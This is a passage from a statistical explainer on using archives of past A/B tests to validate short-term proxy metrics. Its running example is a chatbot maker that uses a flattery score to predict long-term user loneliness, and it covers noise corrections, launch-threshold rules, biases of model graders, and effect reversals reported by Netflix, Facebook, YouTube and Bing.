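2. Draw the line that minimizes the perpendicular distances to the dots, where ordinary regression would minimize the vertical distances.
3. Undo the rescaling.

Round noise widens the cloud of dots equally in every direction, so the line through it keeps the right slope. The analyst needs to know the shape of the noise but not its size. In Bibaut and colleagues' simulations, this method was more precise than subtraction, especially with small experiments, as long as the whole effect on the outcome went through the proxy. When treatments also affected the outcome directly, the method converged on the wrong slope, while subtraction still recovered the right one if those direct effects were unrelated to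 the effects on the proxy.

A fourth method, experiment splitting, comes from Coey and Cunningham (2019), in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*. To estimate a covariance with it, the company would:

1. Divide the users of each experiment into two halves at random, so that each half contains people with and without the change.
2. Estimate the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other.
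3. Calculate the covariance of these estimates across experiments. They come from different people, so they share no noise.
4. Compare the proxy's effect in one half with its effect in the other to get the variance of its true effects, and do the same for the outcome.

The answer depends partly on who happens to fall into which half, so *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) repeats the split many times. Coey and Cunningham also used repeated splits for the related task of improving the estimate from each individual experiment. On 226 tests of Facebook's News Feed, their predictions had a mean squared error 44% lower than the raw estimates and 18% lower than the James-Stein method, a classic way of pulling noisy estimates toward a common value.

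Splitting is probably the easiest of the four to explain to a manager, and it needs no separate estimate of the noise. But each estimate uses only half the users, which doubles its noise variance.

Sigerson and colleagues also list some cruder remedies. A company can run larger experiments, or it can restrict the analysis to the experiments with the strongest effects, which have the least noise relative to signal. With the second remedy, the fitted line depends on a few outliers, and the relation may differ for ordinary changes.

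### Subtraction on eight invented experiments

Suppose the chatbot maker considers another safety proxy, the share of users who tell the chatbot about a personal problem in their first week. Its engineers see this as an early sign of dependence. Half of users do it, and they are lonelier than the rest, with a correlation of 0.5 across users. But suppose also that product changes that encourage people to talk about their problems tend to make them less lonely.

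The company has eight experiments with 2,500 users each. Effects on the proxy are in percentage points, and effects on loneliness are in hundredths of an SD. The company would see only the last two columns.

| Change | True effect on proxy | True effect on loneliness | Estimated effect on proxy | Estimated effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
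| 3 | +2 | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| 4 | +2 | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| 5 | −2 | +2 | 0 | +6 |
| 6 | −2 | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| 7 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | −4 | +4 |

Every column averages zero, so each variance is the average of the squared values, and the covariance of two columns is the average of their products. For the estimates, the products add up to 16, so the covariance is 16/8 = 2.

The noise comes from variation among users. The standard deviation is 50 points for a yes-or-no measure to which half of users answer yes, and 100 hundredths for loneliness. The variances are 2,500 and 10,000, and with a correlation of 0.5 the covariance is 0.5 × 50 × 100 = 2,500. Multiplying these three numbers by 4/2,500 gives the middle column below.

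| | Estimated effects | Noise | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, proxy | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Variance, loneliness | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| Covariance | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Without the correction, the slope is 2/8 = +0.25 and R² is 2²/(8 × 18), or about 0.03. The company would conclude that the proxy is nearly worthless and that getting people to talk about their problems, if anything, makes them lonelier. After the correction, the slope is −2/4 = −0.5 and R² is (−2)²/(4 × 2) = 0.5. The proxy is fairly informative, but in the opposite direction from what the engineers assumed. With more than 5,000 users in each experiment, the uncorrected slope would have had the right sign.

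The correction works perfectly here only because the noise in these invented numbers has exactly its expected size, which would rarely happen with eight real experiments. An estimated variance of 18 would typically be off by about 10, so subtracting the noise variance of 16 would often give the company a negative variance, which is impossible. Even with 200 experiments, the typical error would be about 1.8, nearly as large as the true variance of 2.

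Schultzberg tested the subtraction in simulations of less extreme cases, with 200 experiments, independent noise and a true R² of 0.5. When the noise variance equaled the true variance in both measures, the uncorrected R² averaged 0.13 and the corrected R² averaged 0.53, with a typical error of 0.17. When it was twice the true variance, the corrected R² averaged about 0.58, with a typical error of 0.28. The correction is right or nearly right on average, but one company's estimate from a single archive could still be far off.

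It also depends on accurate standard errors. In another of his simulations, the reported standard errors were 20% too small, and the estimated R² was 0.34 when the true value was 0.60.

### The correction at Netflix

Bibaut and colleagues tried subtraction on 96 comparisons between a changed and a current version of Netflix. They used one short-term and one long-term measure, both confidential, that are highly correlated among users. To see how much experiment size matters, they randomly discarded users until each experiment had 15 million, then until each had one million.

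The slope through the estimated effects was about 50% larger at one million users than at 15 million. The changes and their true effects were the same in both cases, so the difference came from noise. Subtracting the noise reduced the bias in the covariance by a median of about 63%.

The researchers could not observe the true covariance, so they measured bias against the corrected covariance from the full experiments. The test therefore shows that the correction gives more consistent estimates across experiment sizes, which is somewhat weaker than showing that the estimates are right. Still, the 50% difference should concern anyone working with surveys. If a chatbot maker measures both its proxy and loneliness on 20,000 people, the noise term is 50 times as large as with a million, assuming the same covariance among users.

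### The best proxy depends on the next experiment

So far, noise has been a problem in the archive. It also affects the new experiment, where the company will see only an estimate of the effect on the proxy. Tripuraneni and colleagues, most of them at Google, therefore judge a proxy by the correlation between its estimated effect in the next experiment and the true effect on the outcome. They call this proxy quality, and it works out as

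proxy quality = true correlation × √(reliability ratio in the next experiment)

A larger experiment has a higher reliability ratio, so the best proxy for a large experiment may not be the best for a small one. For example, the chatbot maker could survey users about loneliness after two weeks or grade the flattery in their chats. Suppose true effects on the early survey correlate at 0.8 with true effects after six months, and true effects on flattery correlate at 0.5. The survey is much noisier. Its noise variance is 300,000/n times the variance of its true effects, compared with 10,000/n for flattery.

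| Users in the next experiment | Quality of early survey | Quality of flattery score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 200,000 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The company should use flattery as its proxy with 20,000 users and the survey with two million. For experiments between those sizes, a weighted combination would do better than either alone if the two carry different information. Tripuraneni and colleagues find the best weights with the mathematics that investors use to balance return against risk. A proxy gets more weight if its effects track the outcome, and less if it is noisy or mostly repeats another proxy.

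They tested this on 307 experiments, each with roughly one million to 100 million users, using three proxies hand-picked by experts. As the experiments got larger, the best weights shifted toward a noisier proxy that tracked the outcome more closely. On experiments held back from the fitting, the adaptive combination did modestly better than the alternatives, with an estimated quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for a combination with fixed weights and 0.26 for the best single proxy.

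When a company grades a proxy offline, the proxy's noise depends on the number of test conversations, and the company can generate more of those without recruiting users. If 2,000 conversations give a standard error of 1 point, 200,000 would give 0.1. The company can therefore choose the proxy whose true effects best track loneliness, even if measuring it precisely takes many conversations.

### When shared noise helps to rank proxies

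Most of this research treats shared noise as contamination. Provenzano (2026) argues in *The Noise Is the Signal* that removing it can make a company choose a worse proxy. He reasons that choosing a proxy only requires ranking the candidates correctly, which a method can do even if all its estimates are wrong.

In his example, proxy A has a true effect covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and a noise covariance of 1.0. Proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. Without any correction, the company would expect to see 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B, which ranks them correctly with a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the noise covariance gives the correct values of 1.0 and 0.8, but it shrinks the gap to 0.2 without reducing the uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments. The company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two proxies correctly as often as the uncorrected method does.

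This works only if proxies that correlate with the outcome among users also tend to have true effects that correlate with it across experiments. Provenzano checked this at the online retailer Zalando, with 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies for profit. He ranked the candidates by how well their effects tracked profit's, using experiment splitting to remove shared noise, and compared that ranking with one based on how strongly their noise correlated with profit's. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.65. But 55 of the candidates were combinations of the same 14 basic measures, and among those 14 alone the correlation was 0.50 and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

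He then simulated archives that resembled Zalando's, where he knew the right order of the proxies. With no correction, the company would order a random pair of proxies correctly 82% of the time. With the slope from Bibaut and colleagues' subtraction method, it would do so 73% of the time, even though he gave the method the exact noise covariance. The best method, at 85%, corrected for the noise in the proxy but not for the shared noise. When he removed the shared noise from the simulation, the uncorrected method fell to 60% and most of the corrections beat it.

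Real experiments that he had held back from the ranking gave a broadly similar order of methods, although no single difference was statistically significant.

Zalando's archive was also a hard case for the corrections. The reliability ratio for profit was only about 0.10, and a few experiments dominated the results so heavily that the effective sample size for a typical proxy was about ten, rather than 262. In simulated archives with that reliability, subtraction never did better than the uncorrected ranking, even with 1,000 experiments, whereas at a reliability of 0.60 it did better with 262. These thresholds are rough, since they changed in a second version of the simulation. All of the evidence also comes from one company.

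In the clickbait example, the noise would lead to choosing the wrong proxy. The same could happen with slow harms, since a measure might correlate with loneliness across users only because lonely people use chatbots differently. Provenzano recommends that companies run the splitting test on their own archives before deciding whether to correct for the noise.

Even where shared noise improves the ranking of proxies, a company can't tell from the ranking how much to trust the top one. The chatbot maker could use an uncorrected ranking to shortlist safety proxies. But to predict how change 201 will affect loneliness, it needs the slope and R² of the true effects, and it still has to remove the noise to estimate them.

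## Turning the estimated relation into a launch decision

Suppose the chatbot maker has removed the noise from its archive and trusts the resulting slope and R². Change 201 lowers the share of flattering replies by two percentage points, so the company can use the slope to predict the change's effect on loneliness. The prediction could be wrong, so the company has to decide how much risk to accept before launching without a six-month experiment.

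Schultzberg proposes a rule with three possible decisions. The company ships a change if, given its proxy score, a bad outcome is unlikely enough. It drops the change without an experiment if, given the score, a good outcome is unlikely enough. Otherwise, it runs the A/B test.

### The ship, test or kill rule

In his customer-support example, higher is better for both the proxy (correct replies) and the outcome (problems that stay solved). The company estimates the new change's effect on the proxy, x, and then takes three steps:

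1. Predict the effect on the outcome: mean outcome effect + b × (x − mean proxy effect). The means come from the archive, and b is the effect covariance divided by the sum of two variances, that of the true proxy effects and that of the noise in x.
2. Calculate the variance that remains around this prediction: v = variance of true outcome effects − b × effect covariance.
3. Assume that the effects follow a normal distribution, and calculate the probability that the true outcome effect is zero or worse. Ship if this is no more than a chosen limit, such as 10%.

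The noise in x appears in step 1 because the company has only an estimate of the new change's effect.

The value of x at which the risk exactly equals the limit is the surrogate threshold effect:

threshold = mean proxy effect + (z√v − mean outcome effect) / b

Here z depends on the limit and is 1.28 for 10%. In Schultzberg's example, past changes raised the proxy by 0.5 points on average and the outcome by 0.05. The true effects have variances of 4 and 0.09 and an R² of 0.6, so their covariance is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) = 0.465. With a standard error of 1 point for the new change, b is 0.465/(4 + 1) = 0.093 and √v is 0.216. The threshold is

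0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) / 0.093 = 2.94 points

Replacing z with −z gives the kill threshold, −3.02 points. About 14% of changes score high enough to ship and 6% score low enough to kill. The company still has to test the other 80%, so a proxy that explains 60% of the variation in outcomes saves it only one experiment in five. Even with an R² of 0.9, it would test more than half of its changes:

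| R² | Ship above | Shipped | Killed | Still tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

A more precise proxy score also helps. With an R² of 0.6, halving the standard error lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points, and doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18.

The risk is 10% only for a change right at the threshold. Most shipped changes score higher, and in the example only 4.9% of them fail to improve the outcome. This margin shrinks if engineers keep adjusting each change until its score just clears the threshold.

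These figures also apply only if the company knows the variances and the covariance exactly. Schultzberg simulated companies that had to estimate them from an archive of 200 past changes, with a limit of 5% on the share of shipped changes that were bad. On average, 3.0% of the changes they shipped were bad, but 13% of the archives produced a rule that broke the limit.

In simulations with a limit of 10%, understating the standard errors by 20% was a relatively safe mistake, because it made the company ship 4% of changes instead of 15%. Correlated noise in the proxy and the outcome was riskier, and it might arise if the company graded and surveyed the same users. With a correlation of 0.5, the company shipped 31% of changes, and 11.6% of those were bad.

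### Setting a limit on harm

For loneliness the direction reverses, since lower is better for both measures. The question changes too. The company usually wants to launch a change for some other reason, such as faster or more accurate replies. It doesn't need the change to reduce loneliness, but it needs to be confident that loneliness won't rise by more than a tolerated amount, h. It can ship if

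x ≤ mean proxy effect + (h − z√v − mean outcome effect) / b

In the earlier example, each point of flattery adds 0.005 SD of loneliness and R² is 0.5. If past changes had no effect on average, then b is 0.004 and √v is 0.011. Change 201, at −2 points, has a predicted effect of −0.008 SD, but there is still a 23% chance that it makes people lonelier.

The acceptable risk depends on how harmful it is to launch a change that breaches the tolerance, compared with delaying an acceptable one. Suppose a breach harms the company and its users nine times as much as they benefit from launching an acceptable change without a six-month wait. The expected harm and benefit of launching are equal when the probability of a breach is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so that is the limit. If a breach is 99 times as harmful, the limit should be 1%. This calculation treats all breaches as equally harmful, although a large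 one would be worse.

The table shows the highest flattery effect that the company could accept, in percentage points:

| Limit on the risk of a breach | Tolerate no increase | Tolerate 0.01 SD | Tolerate 0.02 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| 5% | −4.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| 1% | −6.4 | −3.9 | −1.4 |

With a tolerance of 0.01 SD, the company could ship change 201 at a 10% limit but not at a 1% limit. At a 5% limit, the change is almost exactly at the cutoff. Only about 4% of all changes would qualify at 1%.

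The tolerance matters as much as the limit. An increase of 0.02 SD is larger than it sounds, about what would result if one user in eight raised one of the eight survey answers by a step. In this archive, a randomly chosen change has only an 8% chance of exceeding 0.02 SD, so a company with a 10% limit could launch an average change without looking at flattery.

Small harms can also add up. With a 0.02 SD tolerance and a 10% limit, a change at the threshold has a predicted effect of +0.006 SD. If the effects accumulate, twenty such launches would add 0.12 SD, slightly more than the drop in loneliness among Zhao and colleagues' participants over two weeks without AI assistants. A company using this rule should probably set a yearly cap on total harm as well as a tolerance for each change.

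Schultzberg uses the same limit on the chance of error for shipping a change and for dropping it. A safety team could set a higher limit for dropping, since wrongly dropping a change only loses an improvement. If the company tolerates no increase in harm, a 10% limit would let it drop only changes that raise flattery by at least 3.5 points. If it accepted a 30% chance of dropping a harmless change, it could drop any that raises flattery by more than 1.4 points.

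### How model graders distort the proxy

A model grader makes mistakes that grading more conversations won't average out. Its sensitivity is the share of flattering replies that it marks as flattering. Its specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unmarked. If p is the true share of flattering replies, then

marked share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the grader is equally accurate on the old and new versions, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a true change of 2 points is measured as 1.7 points. This shrinkage is harmless as long as the same factor applies to every change in the archive, because R² stays the same and the slope adjusts to compensate. The company therefore has to keep the same grader, or regrade its old replies when it switches.

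Graders of flattery may be less accurate than that. *PersistBench* (2026) compared one grader's labels with human labels on 50 replies. The reported precision and recall imply that the grader caught 25 of 31 sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 19. Those error rates would shrink a true effect by almost half.

Unequal accuracy is more serious. In Schultzberg's example, a new version of the support chatbot raises the true share of correct replies from 63% to 65%. The grader recognizes 90% of the old version's correct replies but only 87% of the new one's, and wrongly accepts 5% of the incorrect replies from both. The measured shares are

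old version: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30%

A true gain of 2.0 points reads as a loss of 0.25.

For flattery, false alarms matter more than misses, because most replies aren't flattering. Suppose the grader catches 90% of flattering replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If a change lowers the true share of flattering replies from 10% to 8% but also makes replies warmer, so that false alarms rise to 7%, the measured share goes up slightly, from 13.5% to 13.6%, and the company might drop a good change. If a change instead raises the true share from 10% to 12% but makes the flattery subtler, so that the grader catches only 70% of it, the measured share falls from 13.5% to 12.8%, and the company would think it had made the chatbot safer.

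A grader that favors flattering or fluent text may overrate the versions that contain more of it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote replies to make them more flattering and asked which version was better. Three language models used as graders chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The graders also favored vague replies far more than people did. These were 2025 models judging overall quality, so the result applies most directly to proxies like "good answer". A grader told explicitly to look for flattery might do better.

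A grader's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the reply. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared three graders with human ratings of romantic advice, including ratings of indirectness, or vague language where the user needs firm guidance. In GPT-5 Mini's first replies to plainly worded prompts, people marked indirectness 56 percentage points more often than the Gemini 3 Flash grader did. The gap was 13 points in Gemini's own replies, so using this grader to compare the two models would have given a result that was off by 43 points. Two versions of one chatbot will usually be more alike than these two models, but replacing the underlying model could change the style of every reply.

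A good overall accuracy score doesn't rule out the problem. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied a grader that checks whether chatbots make unsupported claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. The grader's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how the user phrased the prompt. Each phrasing had only 48 replies, so chance could explain that spread.

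The evidence from 300 matched cases is stronger. In those cases, a more insistent prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the grader, but by only 2.3 points according to another language model that used a written rubric. The 95% interval for the difference between the two estimates was 1.3 to 12.8 points. The choice of grader can therefore change a comparison, but this result doesn't show which grader people would agree with.

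### What human labels can correct

To correct for this, the company has people label a random sample of replies from both versions. For each version, it subtracts the share of sampled replies that people marked from the share that the grader marked, then subtracts that difference from the grader's share for all of that version's replies. This removes the grader's bias even if the bias differs between versions.

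Correcting for the grader's errors takes many labels. Suppose one reply in ten is flattering and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. With 1,000 labels per version, the correction adds a standard error of about 1 point to the estimated effect, as much as the noise from grading 2,000 conversations. Crayton tried a related correction with 48 labels per condition, which reduced a measured difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

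Labeling only one of the versions to save effort can make the comparison between them less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a grader put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the grader was equally accurate on both models put it 33.0 points behind. A method that used separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and labels can do little to correct the scores of a grader that inaccurate.

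The grader's scores in the archive need checking too. Labeling 1,000 replies from each side of all 200 past changes would take 400,000 labels, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) estimates that a reference label costs about 16 times as much as a grader's score. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the true effects, they act as extra noise in the archive. But if replacing the model causes grading errors and editing the system prompt doesn't, the errors will depend on the type of change and could distort the slope. A reasonable compromise is to label change 201 and a sample of past changes of each type.

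People don't fully agree on what counts as flattery either. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three people labeled each of 300 replies for whether it sided with a user who might be in the wrong, which is one form of flattery. Pairs of annotators agreed 75.2% of the time on average, and the grader agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time. Human labels can only bring the grader closer to what most people call flattery.

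### A test on Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the full procedure on part of a public archive of 32,487 experiments from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. After removing tests with too few views and tests from a period when the randomization had failed, he had 183 headline changes, each from a different experiment.

The proxy was a rating from 0 to 100 by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, of how clearly a headline described what readers would get, without holding back the point to get clicks. The model rated each headline five times. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

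The relation was weak, with a corrected R² of 0.023. Noise was not the main problem, because a strong relation would have been visible with reliability ratios of 0.93 for the proxy and 0.74 for clicks. With a 10% limit, the threshold for shipping was 134 points, but the largest possible improvement was 100, so no change qualified for launch and every one went to an A/B test.

That is the right decision when a proxy predicts almost nothing. But the test is weak evidence of how well model graders could do, because the score measured informativeness and the outcome was clicks. A headline that tells readers the whole story gives them less reason to click. Schultzberg also divided the changes into ten types. R² was at most 0.15 within any type, but each type had only 9 to 27 changes, so these estimates are too uncertain to use.

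In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) used the same archive but had the model predict clicks directly. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the average effect on real readers. Adjusting them to human data with flexible machine-learning models brought the remaining gap within sampling error, but a linear adjustment still missed by 3.8 standard errors. This doesn't contradict the low R², because recovering an average effect is easier than predicting which changes will do well.

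Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes Upworthy as a near-ideal case for such predictions, since the changes are short texts, the outcome is a single click, and language models were trained on a lot of text about what makes headlines engaging. Predicting loneliness after six months has none of these advantages. A flattery score is also more like the informativeness score than the click prediction, because it describes the text but doesn't predict how people will respond to it.

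### Judging a rule by its past results

A company can also evaluate a launch rule without modeling the relation between proxy and outcome. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, ask what the total effect on the outcome would have been if the company had used the rule in all its past experiments. The chatbot maker would add up the effects on loneliness of the changes it would have launched under a flattery threshold. The method doesn't assume a linear relation or a normal distribution, and a manager can easily understand the result.

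The simple version of this calculation suffers from the winner's curse. When a company picks changes because their results look good, it tends to pick those whose results look better than their true effects because of noise. Suppose none of 200 changes has any effect on loneliness, and the company launches each one whose six-month survey shows a decrease. With a standard error of 0.014 SD, it will launch about 100 of them, with an average estimated effect of −0.011 SD. Adding up these estimates gives a total reduction of 1.1 SD, although the true reduction is zero. With 2,000 changes the total would be 11 SD, because only larger experiments, not more of them, reduce the bias per change.

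The same thing happens when the company picks changes using a proxy that shares noise with the outcome. Chou and colleagues therefore use experiment splitting with several groups of users. They apply the decision rule to all but one group, measure the outcome in the group left out, and repeat this for every group. The result is slightly pessimistic because each decision is based on fewer users than the real one would be, but using more groups reduces this bias.

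One study compared three launch rules on 123 past tests at Netflix. In a simple calculation without splitting the data, a rule that accepted significant results on either an old or a new proxy did far better than one that used only the new proxy. With splitting, the two performed about equally, and both still beat the existing rule. Netflix adopted the either-proxy rule, which would have increased the total gain by an estimated 33%. The evidence for an improvement was moderate, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09.

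The chatbot maker scores flattery on separate conversations, so noise in the loneliness surveys doesn't affect which changes it chooses. The simple total would therefore be unbiased for a single threshold fixed in advance. But if the company tries fifty thresholds and keeps the one with the best total, that total is again biased by the winner's curse.

A good total can also hide a serious harm. If a rule leads to the launch of nine changes that each reduce loneliness by 0.01 SD and one that increases it by 0.05 SD, loneliness falls by 0.04 SD in total. A safety team would still want to know about the tenth change. With a standard error of 0.014 SD, it could probably detect an increase that large, but it would often miss one of 0.02 SD.

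Most changes will still go through a six-month experiment, after which the company has both a flattery score and a survey result. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, recommends combining the two, giving the outcome more weight in larger experiments and the proxy more weight when it tracks the outcome more closely. In the flattery example, weighting each source by its precision would give the survey 38% of the weight with 10,000 respondents per group and 86% with 100,000. Those weights assume that the relation estimated from the archive holds for the new change. If the survey shows a clear rise in loneliness and the flattery score predicted none, the company should question that relation before it discounts the survey.

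## What past product experiments have shown and what they did not measure

The launch rule works only if the archive contains each past change's effect on loneliness. Large platforms have records that pair early results with later ones, and the early results usually predict the direction of the later ones correctly. But the later results nearly always measure how much people used a product or how much money it made.

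### Early results usually point the right way

Netflix has published one of the most direct tests. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined whether Netflix would have drawn the same conclusions after two weeks as after two months. They used 200 A/B tests of its personalization algorithms, with 1,098 test groups in total.

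The long-term outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days. The researchers predicted it with a linear surrogate index built from each member's first 14 days of the same measure, so every proxy was an early measurement of the outcome.

The two-week and two-month results led to the same conclusion ("significantly better", "significantly worse" or "no significant difference") about 95% of the time. If Netflix had launched every version that looked significantly better after two weeks, the two-month results would have confirmed 79% of those launches, and none would have turned out significantly worse. Those launches would have included 65% of the versions that were significantly better after two months.

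Zhang and colleagues think the missed improvements are a reasonable tradeoff. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to get the same total gain, but two-week tests could free enough capacity to run up to four times as many. The company has since put a proxy learned from past experiments into regular use. Chou and colleagues report that its testing platform had calculated this proxy for 257 tests when they wrote.

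Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) reported a similar experience at Microsoft in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. They looked for cases where users' adjustment to a change turned a significant effect into a significant one in the opposite direction, and found none. Significant effects more often grew in their original direction.

They also explain why reversals can seem common. Estimates from the first few days are so noisy that they often start far from the final value and then drift toward it, which looks like a trend. In one of their graphs, both groups had the same version of the product, but the estimated effect climbs steadily from a large loss toward zero, and an optimist would expect it to turn positive within two days.

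Sigerson and colleagues cite Google's experience as further evidence that early effects usually have the right sign. Most participants in their workshop weren't very worried about reversals, and they suspected that the published literature overstates them because a reversal makes a more interesting paper. They also found that other proxies often predict an outcome no better than its own short-run version does. For example, return visits in the first week may predict return visits after six months about as well as an elaborate index of clicks, likes and comments.

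Part of this success comes from overlap between the early data and the outcome. In the Netflix study, the company makes its prediction after the first 14 days, which make up 22% of the 63-day average it is predicting. The early and late results also come from the same members, so they share noise and agree more often than the true effects alone would.

### Why agreement is easier than prediction

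Much of the 95% agreement rate at Netflix comes from changes that had no detectable effect. About 79% of the two-month results were statistically insignificant, so an analyst who ignored the early data and always answered "no significant difference" would have agreed with 79% of them.

The study's other figures also suggest that the true rate of agreement was a little below 95%. About 86.5% of the early results were insignificant, compared with 79% of the late ones. Given this 7.5-point gap, the early and late conclusions could have matched in at most 92.5% of cases.

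Agreement is even more likely when experiments are small. If they are too small to detect real effects, each measure will be insignificant about 95% of the time, and two unrelated measures will agree about 90% of the time. The chatbot maker's archive would have a milder version of this problem. With a reliability ratio of 0.5 for loneliness, about 83% of its six-month surveys would show no significant effect, and a proxy that never showed a significant effect would agree with all of those.

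Tripuraneni and colleagues used a stricter score for their 307 experiments. Among the experiments in which the long-term outcome moved significantly, they counted those in which the proxy moved significantly in the same direction, subtracted those in which it moved significantly in the opposite direction, and divided by the total. Their best combination of proxies scored 0.67 out of a possible 1. One individual proxy moved significantly in 37% of all experiments but scored only 0.22, so a sensitive proxy isn't necessarily informative.

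Neither measure checks whether the predicted effect is the right size. Suppose an early survey shows that a change raises loneliness by 0.005 SD, and the effect after six months is 0.015 SD. The signs agree, but a company that tolerates an increase of up to 0.01 SD would have launched the change based on the survey, and the later effect would have exceeded its limit.

This matters less for retention, because a company that wants more returning users can often launch any change that has a positive effect. Sigerson and colleagues note that people at platforms generally judge proxies by whether they lead to the same decisions as the long-term outcome would, and that this standard may be easier to meet than accuracy. A safety team that tolerates small harms but not large ones needs a proxy that predicts the size of the harm more accurately.

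The errors also have different consequences. Netflix grows a little more slowly if it misses a third of its improvements, whereas a company whose safety proxy misses a third of the harmful changes will launch those changes.

### When effects change sign

There are well-documented exceptions to the rule that signs agree. Four of them come from experiments at Facebook, YouTube and Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

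| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends far fewer notifications | Use of Facebook falls | After a year, use is higher than with normal notifications |
| Facebook removes some quality terms from its ranking | After one month, people see about 0.4% more posts | After two years, overall activity is lower |
| YouTube ranks tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time is down 0.5% | After three months, watch time has recovered and is higher than in the holdout group |
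| Bing shows worse search results | For three days, people visit more often | Visits then decline, and the drop is significant after almost two weeks |

In the notification experiment, Facebook sent some users only the few notifications they were likely to find most relevant. The team, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), kept the test going because it had a hunch that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more. A team without that hunch might have stopped the test after a few weeks and recorded the change as a failure.

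*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the second Facebook experiment and the YouTube one. The paper draws on a workshop with people from seven platforms. Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout" was a random group of users whose feeds had fewer safeguards against low-quality content. The biggest effects came from switching off the ranking terms that pushed down clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, so a company that stopped the experiment then could have concluded that its safeguards were bad for business.

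The Bing experiment is the most detailed. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports a 47-day experiment on 2.2 million people, about half of whom were given an older, worse ranking algorithm. On the first day, this group made 3.66 different queries per session, versus 3.57 in the control group, because they had to search more to find the same things. Over the whole experiment, they were active on slightly fewer days (4.500 versus 4.515, a drop of about 0.3%), but they didn't abandon Bing at a higher rate.

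Song and colleagues counted a search as successful if the person clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds. The success rate fell as soon as the results got worse, while the number of visits was still rising. The company could have seen the problem on the first day by checking whether searches were succeeding.

These cases don't necessarily contradict Microsoft's finding, because Kohavi and colleagues counted a reversal only if the early and late effects were both statistically significant. Their search would have missed a change that seemed harmless for two weeks and then did damage. Most tests are also too short to reveal this kind of reversal. Even a comparison of two weeks with two months, like Netflix's, could have missed both of the Facebook reversals and perhaps the YouTube one.

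Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Long tests are expensive, so companies mostly reserve them for their most important changes. The claim that reversals are rare is therefore a reasonable summary of what experienced people have seen, but nobody has an error rate that a chatbot maker could use in its launch rule.

### Effects that keep growing

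An effect can keep its sign and still be much larger after a year than after a month. Advertising experiments show this most clearly, because people gradually change how they respond to ads.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that people who see or click on poor ads on Google's search pages learn to ignore ads in general, while people who see good ones learn to pay attention. Google used the results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures, and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by half. According to the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), showing fewer ads brings in less money at first but more in the long run.

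Sigerson and colleagues add that the learned effects in Google's mobile experiments were still growing after many weeks. At Pandora, an internet radio service, an experiment on the number of audio ads ran for 21 months, and the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. When analysts estimated the long-term effects at Pandora without using the random assignment, their estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

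Growth is not limited to ads. Workshop participants said that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily users can take about a month to reach half of its final size. Google found that its ad effects roughly followed a simple exponential curve. If ranking effects do the same, the share of the final effect that has appeared after t days is

share = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

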